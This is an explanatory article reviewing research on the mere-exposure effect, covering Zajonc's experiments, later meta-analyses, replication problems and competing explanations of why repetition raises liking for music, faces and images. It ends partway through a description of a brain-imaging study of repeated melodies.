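# How repetition, familiarity and acquired taste change what audiences like

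## What is the mere-exposure effect, and how is it tested?

The mere-exposure effect is an increase in liking for something after repeated contact alone, without any reward or new information. Psychologists have reported it for music, paintings, photographs of faces, invented words and foreign writing. It matters for the arts because audiences rarely encounter a song, a painter or a style only once. Repetition can also affect taste in other ways. Liking can fall after too many exposures, which psychologists call satiation, and people can learn to enjoy a kind of work they disliked at first.

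Suppose a listener feels little about a new song when it first plays on the radio, but likes it by the fifth play. Mere exposure is one possible reason. The listener may also have learned to follow the song, and now knows where the melody is heading and catches words they missed before. Perhaps the song kept playing during good evenings with friends, and some of the pleasure of their company carried over to the music, which psychologists call evaluative conditioning. Or the friends may have praised the song. In ordinary life these things happen together, so we can't tell from the change in liking alone which of them caused it.

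In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the social psychologist Robert Zajonc used the word "mere" to separate repetition from other influences on attitudes. He defined mere exposure as exposure that "just makes the given stimulus accessible to the individual's perception", and hypothesized that repeating it is enough to improve a person's attitude to the thing. He did not deny that reward and punishment also change attitudes. Advertising could not show whether repetition alone was enough, because even advertisers who trusted in repetition surrounded the product with attractive pictures. Studies of people getting to know one another could not show this either, because those people also talked and cooperated.

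Learning to follow a work is harder to separate from the effect of exposure, since repetition alone is enough to produce it. *Atonal Music*, a paper on how listeners come to enjoy music without a home key, suggests that a listener who replays one piece may learn what happens next in it, while a listener who hears many such pieces may form looser expectations about the style. *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* starts from the idea that each hearing trains the listener to take in more complexity. *Atonal Music* treats this learning as a way that exposure produces liking, so it need not be a rival explanation. Experimenters can at least measure understanding and enjoyment separately. John Sloboda and colleagues did so with repeated live performances of contemporary pieces, in two naturalistic studies and one laboratory study. Listeners' ratings of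 how well they understood the music and would remember it rose in all three. Their enjoyment also rose, except for one piece that they had liked well at the first hearing.

### Exposure, liking, recognition and audience response

An exposure is one occasion on which a person sees or hears a work, even if they didn't choose it or pay attention to it. Music also repeats within a piece, and *Neural Correlates of Familiarity in Music Listening*, a review of brain-imaging research, distinguishes this from repetition across pieces and across hearings. Each play of a song counts as one exposure, even if the chorus returns four times.

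Liking is a person's stated evaluation of the work, usually a number on a scale. Recognition is the ability to tell that one has encountered the work before. People can recognize a work without liking it, such as an advertising jingle they know by heart and detest. In *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner recorded liking and memory as separate outcomes of the same listening. Audience response is whatever a platform or producer can count, such as plays, completions, ratings or purchases.

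Play counts depend on more than how much people like a song. Radio stations and playlists play songs that listeners didn't choose, and a person may play a song out of curiosity or to learn the words. People also replay songs they already like, so a high count can be either a result or a cause of liking.

Given a free choice, people and animals tend to turn toward new things. Zajonc argued that they do so because they are unsure of them, not because they prefer novelty. He cited another psychologist, Harrison, who had measured liking in one group of people and exploration in another. The items that one group explored most tended to be those that the other group liked least. The correlation between exploration and liking was −.69 for nonsense words, −.69 for Chinese characters and −.60 for photographs of men's faces. Strange photographs are very different from pop songs, so Harrison's figures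 don't imply that people play songs they dislike. But they clearly show that people can approach something without liking it.

### Early observations and classroom studies

The German scholar Gustav Fechner described the idea long before it had its current name. His 1876 treatise on aesthetics, *Vorschule der Aesthetik*, held that the finer impressions often need repetition and practised attention to reach full strength, but that further repetition blunts them and may turn pleasure into disgust. He gave the examples of tobacco, which displeases every beginner and later gives pleasure, and beer, whose bitterness most children dislike. He also wrote that wine in Greece took on a taste of pitch from the skins that held it, which repelled newcomers, while habitual drinkers missed the taste when it was absent. Fechner thought that whole periods could grow used to a style of art in the same way,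 then tire of it through excess and turn to its opposite. He offered no experimental evidence, and tobacco and alcohol are poor examples of mere exposure because they also reward their users in other ways.

Most of the early tests used music. For *Experimental Studies in the Psychology of Music* (1903), one of the first works Zajonc discusses, Meyer played "oriental" music to his students 12 to 15 times in succession. Most of them reported liking the pieces better at the end than at the start. One student, H. T. Moore, said this was because he had become "more used to the successive chords", which sounds much like learning to follow the music. Twenty years later, Moore and a colleague, Gilliland, played jazz and classical records to their own students once a week for 25 weeks. Liking for the classical records rose, but liking for the jazz did not change. In 1927, Downey and Knapp played a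 varied programme to 33 students once a week for five weeks, and liking rose for every piece except the patriotic song *Columbia, the Gem of the Ocean*.

Zajonc found these results fairly consistent but less than compelling. Most of the studies took place in classrooms, with the teacher as experimenter. Students often gave their opinions aloud, so classmates could follow them, and the experimenters often announced their own preferences beforehand. A rise in liking could therefore come from social approval as easily as from repetition. Few of the studies varied which work received which number of plays.

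### Zajonc's correlations

Zajonc's 1968 monograph opens with a news story about a student at Oregon State University who attended a class for two months inside a big black bag, with only bare feet showing. According to the professor, the other students' hostility turned to curiosity and finally to friendship. Zajonc used the story to introduce the hypothesis. It has no value as a test because it covers one student in one class, with no comparison case, and the twenty classmates were free to discuss the bag among themselves.

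Zajonc drew his evidence from two sets of correlations and two sets of experiments. The first set of correlations linked the pleasantness of words to how often they appear in print. In a standard count of American texts, "happiness" occurred 761 times and "unhappiness" 49 times. Zajonc asked 100 students to pick the more favourable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, and in 126 pairs the favoured word was also the more common one. For 555 adjectives describing people, the correlation between likeability and the logarithm of word frequency was .83.

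The other correlations concerned the things that words name. Students rated countries, cities, trees, fruits, vegetables and flowers higher when their names were more common, with rank correlations between .81 and .89. Word counts are only a rough guide to how often students encounter the things themselves, so Zajonc also compared the ratings of seven vegetables with the tonnage that American farms produced, and found a correlation of .96.

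These correlations are impressively high, but they are weak evidence about cause. People may like roses because roses are common, or growers may plant so many roses because people like them. Three years earlier, Zajonc (1965) had made the same point about corn in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, a technical report on the same research. Americans grow a lot of corn because they like it, and they may like it partly because they see so much of it. Word counts are also hard to interpret because English seems to have more different negative words than positive ones, so each negative word may be rarer simply because there are more alternatives to it. The most convincing correlation is the .84 between how common a letter is and how much people like its shape, because liking a letter's shape doesn't make people use it more often in English. Even so, people might like common letters because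 they are easier to read. To test whether exposure itself causes liking, an experimenter has to control how often each person encounters each item.

### The two-stage design

In a mere-exposure experiment, people encounter some items more often than others, then rate the items. Zajonc built on an earlier study by Johnson, Thomson and Frincke, who had shown everyone the nonsense word "jandara" ten times and "mecburi" once. If people then rated "jandara" higher, the reason could have been either the ten showings or the sound of the word. Johnson, Thomson and Frincke had also collected ratings before the exposures, which gave every word an extra showing. Zajonc's first experiment corrected both faults.

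1. Zajonc took twelve seven-letter nonsense words and set six exposure counts: 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 25, with two words at each count.
2. Seventy-two people took part, in six groups of twelve. The pairing of words with counts changed from group to group, so that every word appeared at every count for someone. This is counterbalancing.
3. Each participant, alone with the experimenter, saw 86 cards in random order for about two seconds each. The experimenter pronounced the word and the participant repeated it. The stated purpose was to study how people pronounce foreign words.
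4. The experimenter then announced that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked the participant to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each meant something bad or something good. The list included the two words that the participant had never seen.
5. Zajonc averaged the ratings at each exposure count and compared the averages.

Experimenters who also want to measure memory do well to test it last. In *Listen, Learn, Like! Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Involved in the Mere Exposure Effect*, a brain-imaging experiment, participants rated how much they liked melodies while in the scanner. They were asked only later which ones they recognized, and did not know beforehand that a memory test was coming.

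An invented example shows how the calculation works and why counterbalancing matters. Three groups of listeners rate three melodies from 0 to 6. Before rating them, each group hears one melody ten times, another twice, and the third not at all.

| | No plays | Two plays | Ten plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melody A | 4.0 (group 1) | 4.6 (group 2) | 5.0 (group 3) |
| Melody B | 3.0 (group 3) | 3.6 (group 1) | 4.0 (group 2) |
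| Melody C | 2.0 (group 2) | 2.6 (group 3) | 3.0 (group 1) |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Ten plays raised the average rating by 1.0 point, from 3.0 in the first column to 4.0 in the last. An experimenter who tested only group 1 would have concluded the opposite. That group gave 4.0 to the melody it had never heard and 3.0 to the one it had heard ten times, because it happened to get the most attractive melody at zero plays and the least attractive at ten. Averaging over all three groups cancels the differences between melodies and leaves the effect of exposure.

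### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, all twelve words received higher ratings after 5, 10 or 25 showings than after 0, 1 or 2. If exposure made no difference, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 4,000. However, participants had said the words aloud, so practice in pronouncing them might have raised the ratings, and a separate group of 22 students found the better-rated words easier to pronounce (a correlation of .46). Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with made-up characters that resembled Chinese writing, which participants could only look at. A further experiment used yearbook photographs of male students. Zajonc presented it as a study of visual memory, and this time he asked participants directly how much they liked the men pictured.

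| Material | What participants rated | Average, never seen | Average, seen 25 times | Items that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | Goodness of meaning | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | Goodness of meaning | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs of men | How much they might like the man | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

The midpoint of the scale is 3, so 25 exposures moved the average from slightly unfavourable to slightly favourable, a gain of roughly one point. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, give a better estimate of the effect's typical size than one researcher's three experiments.

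Participants in the tests with words and characters were also guessing at a meaning, which is a little different from reporting how much they liked something. Zajonc expected that a direct question about liking would have given the same result, but later work makes that less safe to assume. In *Sequence redundancy, rating dimensions, and the exposure effect*, Kail and Freeman (1973) found that the effect of repeated exposure differed significantly from one rating scale to another. In another of their experiments, which used sequences of nonsense syllables, they found no significant differences in preference.

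### The shape of the curve

Zajonc made a specific claim about how liking grows. Ratings rose in a roughly straight line when he plotted them against the logarithm of the number of exposures, which amounts to

liking ≈ a + b · log(n),

where n is the number of exposures (one or more, since zero has no logarithm), a is the rating after a single exposure and b says how steeply liking climbs. On such a curve each doubling of n adds the same amount. Going from 1 exposure to 2 helps as much as going from 10 to 20, so every further exposure adds less than the one before.

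Zajonc used the logarithmic rule to explain why Amster and Glasman found no effect when they tried the procedure with ordinary English words. Under that rule, the gain from ten extra showings is about 240 times as large for a word seen once before as for a word seen 1,000 times. Repetition should therefore increase liking most for works that are new to their audience and hardly at all for those it already knows well. Consistent with this, unusual or unfamiliar material tended to gain more than familiar material in the early music studies.

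Zajonc did not claim that liking keeps rising forever, as a logarithmic curve does. His experiments stopped at 25 exposures, and he asked whether attitudes might become negative beyond some number of repetitions. One study he cited pointed in that direction. In 1953, Alpert played sounds with unfamiliar rhythms to listeners, who found them unpleasant at first, came to like them after repeated presentations, and grew indifferent with still more repetition.

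## How large is the effect, and does it replicate?

In 1989 the psychologist Robert Bornstein published a meta-analysis of 208 mere-exposure experiments from the twenty years after Zajonc's monograph. The average correlation between exposure and liking was r = .26.

The correlation r measures how closely liking follows exposure, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (exposure perfectly predicts liking). Squaring r gives the share of the variation in ratings that exposure accounts for, which is about 7% when r is .26. The other 93% comes from factors such as the items themselves and the raters' tastes.

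With an r of .26, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated item would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new item about 65 times in 100, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve and there are equal numbers of both kinds. If exposure made no difference, the repeated item would be rated higher 50 times in 100. Many researchers instead use d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual ratings). An r of .26 corresponds to a d of about 0.54, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect.

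### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Bornstein found that the size of the effect varied with the material, the procedure and the participants:

- Drawings and paintings gained less than most other material.
- Complex items tended to gain more than simple ones.
- Brief exposures raised liking more than long ones.
- A sequence that mixed several items produced a moderate effect. A sequence that repeated a single item produced no significant effect.
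- Items that people clearly remembered gained less than items they didn't recognize.
- The effect was larger when some time passed between the exposures and the rating.
- Children showed a weaker effect than adults.

Most of these results come from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways, so they are less certain than the overall average. The result for recognition is especially doubtful. In *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, Fox and Burns ran three experiments with items shown too briefly for people to recognize and found no gain in liking.

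In *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues even found the reverse of Bornstein's pattern, with a more robust effect among participants who correctly remembered how often each item had appeared. They recruited 3,623 visitors to a research website for three experiments with made-up words and unknown food brands. They inferred liking indirectly, for example from how quickly people could sort a word together with pleasant words, and repetition raised it on two of their three measures.

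### The 2017 re-examination

A single correlation hides how many exposures each experiment compared. One experimenter may set new items against items seen five times, and another against items seen fifty times. For this reason Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, analysed curves. They drew 268 of them from 81 articles and fitted each with a quadratic equation, which in its simplest form is

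liking = a + b·n + c·n²,

where n is the number of exposures. A positive b means that liking rises at first, and a negative c means that the gains shrink and can eventually turn into losses. On average b was positive and c was negative, though this pattern held for visual material and not for sounds. The average effect is therefore a rise, but its size depends on how many exposures one counts. Montoya and colleagues also found the pattern in sequences that repeated a single item, where Bornstein had found no significant effect.

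*The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, a Duke University dissertation (Smith, 2025), cites recent meta-analytic estimates from d = 0.22 for Chinese characters to d = 0.41 for polygons. At those sizes, a random rating of a repeated item would be higher than a random rating of an unrepeated one about 56 to 61 times in 100, somewhat less often than Bornstein's average implies. But Smith elsewhere gives almost the same range as values of r, which would make the effects about twice as large, so these figures can't settle whether the effect has shrunk since 1989.

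### Faces and voices

*Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes the most direct challenge to the effect, which came from researchers who wanted to use it. Jason Chow of Vanderbilt University and colleagues hoped that photographs of staff and fellow residents might help older people settle into a care home. They first wanted to check that repetition makes people like faces more, and they suspected that the effect would be stronger in old age.

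Chow's team ran four very similar experiments, each with about 50 adults aged 18 to 35 and about 50 aged 65 to 80. Participants looked at 24 neutral faces, some more often than others, and identified the gender of each so that they had to pay attention. After a break of five to ten minutes, they saw 48 faces, half of them new, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they thought they would like each person. In every experiment, the researchers found "substantial evidence against" an effect of repetition on liking in both age groups.

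They then looked for faults in their procedure. Leaving out people who had done badly at the gender task did not change the result, and the time of day made no difference. Both age groups preferred the younger faces, as in earlier research, so the ratings could detect a real preference. This check is useful, but a preference for young faces may be much stronger than any effect of repetition, and therefore easier to detect.

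Chow and colleagues considered two main explanations. One is a decline effect, in which a finding shrinks or vanishes as evidence accumulates, often because researchers test a broader range of people than the original studies did. The other is that people are reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on a photograph, but wouldn't be reluctant to judge a song. Reluctance can't be the full explanation, because the participants were willing to rate young faces above old ones. Exposure had also increased liking for Zajonc's yearbook photographs, though less than for his words and characters.

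Other experiments with faces and voices are also inconsistent. In *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference* (2024), some participants meditated briefly before they saw a set of neutral faces. Participants who did not meditate rated familiar and new faces almost equally (4.27 and 4.30). The two meditation groups preferred the familiar faces by 0.32 and 0.38 points. The three groups had only about 70 participants in total, so the difference needs a larger test.

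With voices, liking may even fall before it rises. In *The uncanny valley of familiarly unfamiliar voices*, 238 university students listened to speakers reading sentences. They liked new voices more than voices they had heard two or five times, but they liked a voice more if they had heard it eight times. A second experiment, which used single words, had 88 participants, too few to settle the matter.

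### Paintings

Smith's own experiments are closer to the arts. In the first, online participants saw 32 abstract paintings three times each, for three seconds at a time, and judged whether the colours were warm or cool. They then rated how much they liked those paintings and 32 new ones.

For the next experiment, Smith kept only the 20 paintings that had gained most from repetition in the first. One group rated how much they liked the paintings, and the other rated how much the paintings moved them, meaning how beautiful, compelling or powerful they found each one, even if it was also strange or ugly. The last experiment used Chinese characters, which had produced the effect before, to check that the procedure could produce it.

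| Material | People | Exposures before rating | Rated for | Average, new | Average, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 abstract paintings | 87 | 3 | Liking | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 20 of the same paintings | 82 | 3 | Liking | 2.98 | 2.97 |
| The same 20 paintings | 84 | 3 | Being moved | 3.19 | 2.96 |
| 24 Chinese characters | 36 | 5 | Beauty | 3.38 | 3.44 |

All the scales ran from 1 to 5. Repetition did not change how much participants liked the paintings. In the first experiment, Smith's statistical model gave a probability of more than 99% that any difference was too small to matter in practice. The second result is more informative because it concerned the paintings that had seemed to benefit from repetition. Their gains disappeared in a new sample, so the gains were probably due to chance.

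Ratings of being moved fell by 0.23 points, a statistically significant drop. Both groups in this experiment saw the same paintings the same number of times, so the result depended on what they were asked to rate. An audience could keep liking a picture just as much while being less moved by it.

However, three exposures are few compared with Zajonc's 25, and the check with Chinese characters was inconclusive. Smith based that check on a 1984 experiment by Temme, in which five repetitions raised ratings of Chinese characters but not of abstract paintings. Using a statistical model, Smith estimated a 95% chance that the characters' small gain in beauty was real, but could not rule out a gain too small to matter. Smith's and Temme's results therefore agree about paintings, and they fit Bornstein's finding that drawings and paintings gain less than other material.

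### Publication bias

A meta-analysis overstates an effect if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, cites five published studies that failed to find the expected effect and suggests that more failures could have gone unpublished. Smith raises the same possibility. These are suspicions, and they don't show how much the average effect would fall if the missing experiments were included.

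Publishing only significant results could greatly exaggerate the effect. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.2, and many researchers test it by comparing two groups of 30 people. With groups that small, a result is statistically significant only if the observed d is above about 0.52. If journals printed only the significant increases in liking, the published average would be more than two and a half times the true effect. Most mere-exposure experiments ask each person to rate both repeated and new items, which gives a more precise comparison, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

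Chance can also make one experiment succeed and the next fail. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, showed about 100 American adults a mix of Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking was −0.28 for unseen items, 0.05 for items seen three times and 0.30 for items seen nine times. The difference between zero and nine exposures is a d of roughly 0.4.

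Mrkva and Van Boven then repeated the experiment with another 105 people and the same kinds of material. This time liking rose only from 0.07 to 0.18, a d of about 0.1, which was not statistically significant. If only the first experiment had been published, the effect would look much stronger. Participants in the second experiment also had to watch for one particular item, and Mrkva and Van Boven thought this task might have weakened the effect, though they allowed that the difference might be random.

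Preregistration reduces this risk. Researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data, so they can't choose whichever analysis works. Van Dessel and colleagues preregistered their third experiment, on food brands. *Headlines win elections* (2023) reports four preregistered experiments in which people browsed invented online newspapers for share prices while one of two candidates' names kept appearing in the headlines. Participants then tended to vote for the name they had seen more often, unless the news about the candidate was decidedly negative. But voting for a candidate isn't the same as liking them, and follow-up analyses suggested that participants inferred from the frequent coverage that the candidate was vigorous, which goes beyond mere exposure.

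### Which materials and designs still give an effect

The best recent evidence for the effect comes from studies of unfamiliar melodies. In *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward*, Kathios, Sachs and colleagues (2023) preregistered a series of nine studies with 1,185 adults. They composed melodies in the Bohlen–Pierce scale, which starts again when the frequency of a note triples, whereas most scales start again when it doubles. No established musical culture uses this scale, so hardly anyone could have grown up with music like it.

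In the first four studies, each with more than 160 people, participants heard some melodies up to 14 or 16 times and others only a few times or not at all. Their stated task was to listen for a wavering note. Across the series, people came to like the melodies they had heard more often, as long as the melodies followed the pattern of the new music. Listeners in the United States and China learned to like them in similar ways.

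Some experiments still find the effect with made-up words and Chinese characters, but Mrkva and Van Boven's second experiment and Smith's check show that it can be too small to detect with 100 people or fewer. The evidence for faces and abstract paintings is even weaker.

The size of the effect depends on the design of the experiment as well as the material. Mrkva and Van Boven compared earlier experiments in which people had seen certain Chinese characters nine times. Average liking for those characters was 0.77 when the other characters in the series appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. Because these were different experiments with different participants, Mrkva and Van Boven ran their own test, varying an item's number of exposures separately from its frequency relative to the other items. Higher relative frequency raised liking,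 but the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. If that holds for music, a radio station could make listeners like one song more by playing it more often than the rest, but playing every song twice as often would have little effect.

The effect also depends on when people rate the images. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, published in 2026, contrasts two lines of research on repeated images. Liking tends to rise in experiments that collect ratings only after all the showings, but it tends to fall when people rate the same image at every showing.

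Experimenters are also more likely to find a gain if participants actively hold the items in mind. Kirby had students memorize four letters and press a key to indicate whether each letter on the screen was one of them. The students saw four other letters just as often, but when asked which letters were more attractive, they tended to choose the memorized ones (d = 0.34). Zajonc had presented his photograph experiment as a study of visual memory, so some of his participants may have been memorizing the faces too. Part of the gain in experiments like his could therefore come from mental effort rather than exposure alone.

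## Why would seeing or hearing something again make people like it more?

Repetition makes an item easier to take in, makes it seem less strange, and may make it stand out from the items around it. Psychologists have based a different explanation of the mere-exposure effect on each of these changes. More than one could be right, but they lead to different predictions about when liking should rise.

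### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is the ease with which the mind takes in a stimulus. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004), argue that people like whatever they can process easily. Applied to repetition, their account has three steps:

1. Repeated contact makes an item easier to perceive.
2. Perceiving something easily feels mildly pleasant, perhaps because ease is a sign that recognition is going well, or that the item is familiar and so unlikely to do harm.
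3. The person takes this pleasant feeling for a reaction to the item itself, and reports liking it.

If this is right, anything that makes an item easier to perceive should raise liking, even if people see the item only once. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments* (1998). They showed people slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, such as a desk, a bird or a plane. Just before each picture, they flashed an outline of either the same object or a different one, too briefly for anyone to notice. People recognized the pictures faster after a matching outline, and liked them more.

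A matching outline briefly shows the object's shape, so this test doesn't fully remove repetition. In another test from the same series, which did remove it, people judged circles prettier when the circles contrasted strongly with their background. They might simply have liked strong contrast, so Reber and Schwarz later varied how long the circles stayed on the screen. Contrast helps people see most when they have little time to look. It affected the ratings at short durations but not at ten seconds, when everyone could easily see even the faint circles. If people had simply liked contrast, it should have affected the ratings at ten seconds too.

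There is also evidence that easy processing feels good even before people give an opinion. Winkielman and Cacioppo recorded the electrical activity of facial muscles while people looked at pictures. Within three seconds, and before participants gave their ratings, pictures that were easier to process produced more activity in the muscle used for smiling. Activity in the frowning muscle did not change.

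Winkielman and Fazendeiro tested the last step, in which people credit the feeling to the item. People liked a picture more if a related word came before it, such as "key" before a picture of a lock. The experimenters then played an ambiguous piece of new-age music at half speed. Participants who were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind still preferred the pictures that followed related words. The preference disappeared among those who were told that the music might affect their feelings. Participants had apparently been judging the pictures by a pleasant feeling, and they stopped relying on it when they had another explanation for it.

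Setting a feeling aside in this way is called discounting. Bornstein and D'Agostino found that people also discount ease when they know that repetition caused it. Their model differs slightly from that of Reber and colleagues in treating ease as a neutral experience that people have to interpret. People who are asked how much they like something may interpret the ease as liking. Fang (2007) compared the two models in marketing research, where it was unclear which better explained the effect.

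The facial recordings support the version in which ease is pleasant in itself, and so does the experiment with circles. Participants who were asked how ugly the circles were rated those with strong contrast as less ugly. If ease were neutral and people attributed it to whatever the experimenter asked about, those circles should have seemed uglier. Chenier also reported finding no evidence for Bornstein and D'Agostino's model in a doctoral dissertation.

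These experiments show convincingly that ease can raise liking, but not how much of the effect of repetition comes from ease. In *Neurophysiological Evidence that Perceptions of Fluency Produce Mere Exposure Effects*, Addante and Leynes tried to connect ease with the effect of repetition by varying the clarity of images while they recorded the brain's electrical responses. They concluded that perceived ease produces the effect.

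### Learned safety

Zajonc preferred an explanation based on many animals' wariness of new things, which could be dangerous. In *Mere Exposure* (2001), he suggested that repeated exposure could be a form of classical conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to one thing because something else regularly comes with it. On this account, nothing bad happens when the item appears in a mere-exposure experiment, so it becomes a signal of safety and people respond to it with a good feeling.

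*Cardiovascular change during encoding predicts the nonconscious mere exposure effect* (2014) divides the process into four phases. The item must be new, provoke a reflexive fear, and then return without any threat. A positive feeling then replaces the fear as it fades. This account predicts that the body's reaction to new items is connected to later liking. As the title indicates, changes in the heart and circulation during the exposures did predict the effect. But the heart also responds to interest and effort, so the result isn't specific to fear.

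Learned safety also predicts that repeated items should make people less uneasy. Mrkva and Van Boven asked participants about this in the experiments with Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of a painting. In the first experiment, average unease on a scale from 1 to 5 fell from 2.00 for unseen items to 1.77 for items seen nine times. In the second, it did not fall. The items were hardly frightening even when new, so there was little fear for repetition to remove. Most songs and pictures are hardly frightening either, so learned safety may better explain why people come to like strangers' faces, or music they find disturbing, than why they come to like an ordinary pop song.

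Zajonc denied that processing fluency could explain the mere-exposure effect. Reber and colleagues see less conflict, because the mind may use ease of processing as an early sign that something is familiar and therefore safe. However, they point out that fluency also explains preferences that don't depend on repetition. For example, people find a high-contrast circle prettier than a faint one, even though it is no safer.

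### Liking without recognition

Psychologists had long assumed that people come to like an item because they get to know it. If so, being exposed to an item shouldn't make people like it more when they can't recognize it. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) tested this in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized* by making the exposures so brief and dim that recognition fell to chance.

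The experimenters drew 20 irregular black octagons and divided them into two sets of ten. Each of 24 participants saw every octagon in one set five times, in random order, for one millisecond at a time. Filters dimmed the light. The experimenters told participants that they wouldn't really be able to see the images, but asked them to pay close attention and acknowledge every flash.

Participants then saw ten pairs of octagons, one old and one new, for a full second each. They said which octagon they liked better, which they had seen before, and how sure they were. Half judged liking first, and the rest judged recognition first. Someone guessing would pick the old octagon 50% of the time.

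| Confidence in the answer | Old octagon chosen as the one seen before | Old octagon chosen as the one liked better |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 47% | 48% |
| Half-sure | 49% | 63% |
| Sure | 45% | 60% |
| All answers | 48% | 60% |

Sixteen of the 24 participants preferred the octagons they had been shown before overall, but only five recognized them better than chance. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc concluded that people may be able to form preferences without relying much on the systems they use for thinking and remembering.

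The result on liking is reasonably strong, but the result on recognition is less precise than it looks. The participants made 240 recognition choices in total. If those choices were independent, the margin of error was about six percentage points, so the true recognition rate could have been as high as 54%. The experiment also doesn't rule out processing fluency as an explanation, since an item might be easier to perceive the second time even if the person doesn't remember it.

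If people could sense that ease, the way they searched their memory may partly explain why the old octagons didn't feel familiar. When items look alike, people tend to look for a distinctive detail, which they couldn't have picked up from a brief flash. In later experiments, people saw a rapid stream of similar pictures, such as chairs or leaves, for 40 milliseconds each. When asked which picture in a pair they had seen, they chose the old one 53% of the time, which was not reliably above chance. Other participants were falsely told that both pictures were new and that one of them resembled an earlier picture overall. They chose the old one 59% of the time, so they evidently had some memory of the pictures and could use it when they judged the whole image.

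Other researchers doubt that unnoticed exposures raise liking at all. Fox and Burns found no gain, and Mrkva and Van Boven cite four more recent papers suggesting that the effect may be smaller or absent when people are unaware of the exposures. In one of those, the experimenters checked on every trial whether participants had been aware of the image, and liking rose only if they had. The question matters mainly for theory, because Zajonc used unnoticed exposures as evidence that liking doesn't depend on memory, whereas in ordinary listening and viewing people usually know that something is playing or on display.

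### Salience

Mrkva and Van Boven argue that an item shown more often than the others becomes more salient, meaning that it stands out from its surroundings, and that it therefore draws attention and produces a stronger reaction. They expected repeated items to receive more extreme ratings as well as higher ones. An item that people already dislike should therefore gain less, because the stronger reaction pushes its rating down while repetition raises liking.

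In their first experiment, ratings of how much an item stood out rose from 2.87 for unseen items to 4.38 for items seen nine times, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings of liking became only slightly more extreme, with their average distance from the neutral point growing from 1.02 to 1.18 out of a possible 3. In a later experiment with pleasant and unpleasant words, this distance did not change significantly.

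The prediction about surroundings was more accurate. Mrkva and Van Boven divided 400 adults into groups. One group saw a series in which some items appeared once, some three times and some nine times. The other groups saw series in which every item appeared equally often, so that none could stand out by its frequency.

| What people saw | Average liking, one showing | Average liking, nine showings | Gain |
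|---|---|---|---|
| A mixed series | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| A series with equal showings | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

Repetition raised liking more than twice as much in the mixed series. But the smaller gain was also statistically significant, so standing out from the other items can't be the whole explanation.

Salience should also raise liking without extra exposures. In Mrkva and Van Boven's second experiment, participants had to watch for one item and liked it much more than the rest (0.69 against 0.04), but this may be because finding a target is rewarding in itself. Another experiment avoided this problem by making one item dark grey among light grey ones, or light grey among dark ones. Liking for the odd one out still increased. Since it could be either the darker or the lighter item, a preference for dark shapes can't explain the result.

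Mrkva and Van Boven also estimated statistically that, in the first experiment, salience accounted for about three times as much of the effect of repetition as ease or unease did. But the same people rated the same items on similar scales for all these measures, which can make ratings correlate even when one doesn't cause the other. The experiments that changed salience directly are better evidence.

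Salience can't easily explain the gain in liking that Montoya and colleagues found in sequences of a single repeated item, because the item had nothing to stand out from.

### Perceptual learning

People who practise looking at or listening to something often become better at perceiving it. *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, by the philosopher Nanay, treats mere exposure as a case of this perceptual learning. The paper is part of a dispute with James Cutting over whether exposure undermines claims about artistic value. Nanay argues that the learning happens late in perception, after the mind has combined information from different senses and selected what to attend to. Liking should therefore depend on what people noticed in the item, and not only on what reached their eyes or ears.

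The best test uses the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal. Repeatedly looking at it made people like rabbits more, but only if they had seen it as a rabbit. Everyone saw the same lines, so the difference came from how people interpreted them. In another experiment that Nanay cites, people who had repeatedly seen an object liked it more when they later recognized it by touch, but touching an object first did not make people like the sight of it more.

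Nanay also cites evidence that the effect disappears when people don't attend to the item. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's results with octagons are compatible with this, because participants had been asked to watch every flash. It is harder to reconcile with an earlier experiment they describe, in which Wilson gave people a listening task that badly impaired their memory for other sounds, yet liking for those sounds still rose with repetition. Perceptual learning describes how perception improves but doesn't explain why the improvement should be pleasant. Processing fluency could explain that.

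### What a brain scan of repeated melodies found

Green, Bærentsen and colleagues (2012), in *Listen, Learn, Like!*, looked for the effect in the brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nerve activity. They composed 30 melodies, each a single line of notes lasting 13 seconds. For about an hour, 21 participants listened for out-of-tune notes as they heard 18 of the melodies two, eight or 32 times each. In the scanner, they rated how much they liked these melodies and six new ones, and then took a memory test.

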